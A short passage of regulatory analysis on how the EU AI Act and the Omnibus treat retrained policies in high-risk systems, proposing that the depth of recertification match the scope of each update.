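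The AI Act has a stricter rule for high-risk systems that it still regulates directly. A provider may keep selling a model that was on the market before the duties begin, but must comply in full if the model's design changes significantly. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining a policy on new data counts as a significant change.

A reasonable rule would match the new checks to what the update could affect. If the update changes neither the tasks nor the tester's inputs, the approval of a proven braking function can stand, but the developer should remeasure the error rates of learned checks on the new policy's proposals before release. If the update adds a task, a tool or a higher speed, the hazard analysis has to be reopened, and the outside body should reassess the limits if it assessed the original ones. The manufacturer and the certifier could agree in advance on these categories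 and on the test results that would block a release. An outsider would need the update records to check that the manufacturer had put each change in the right category.
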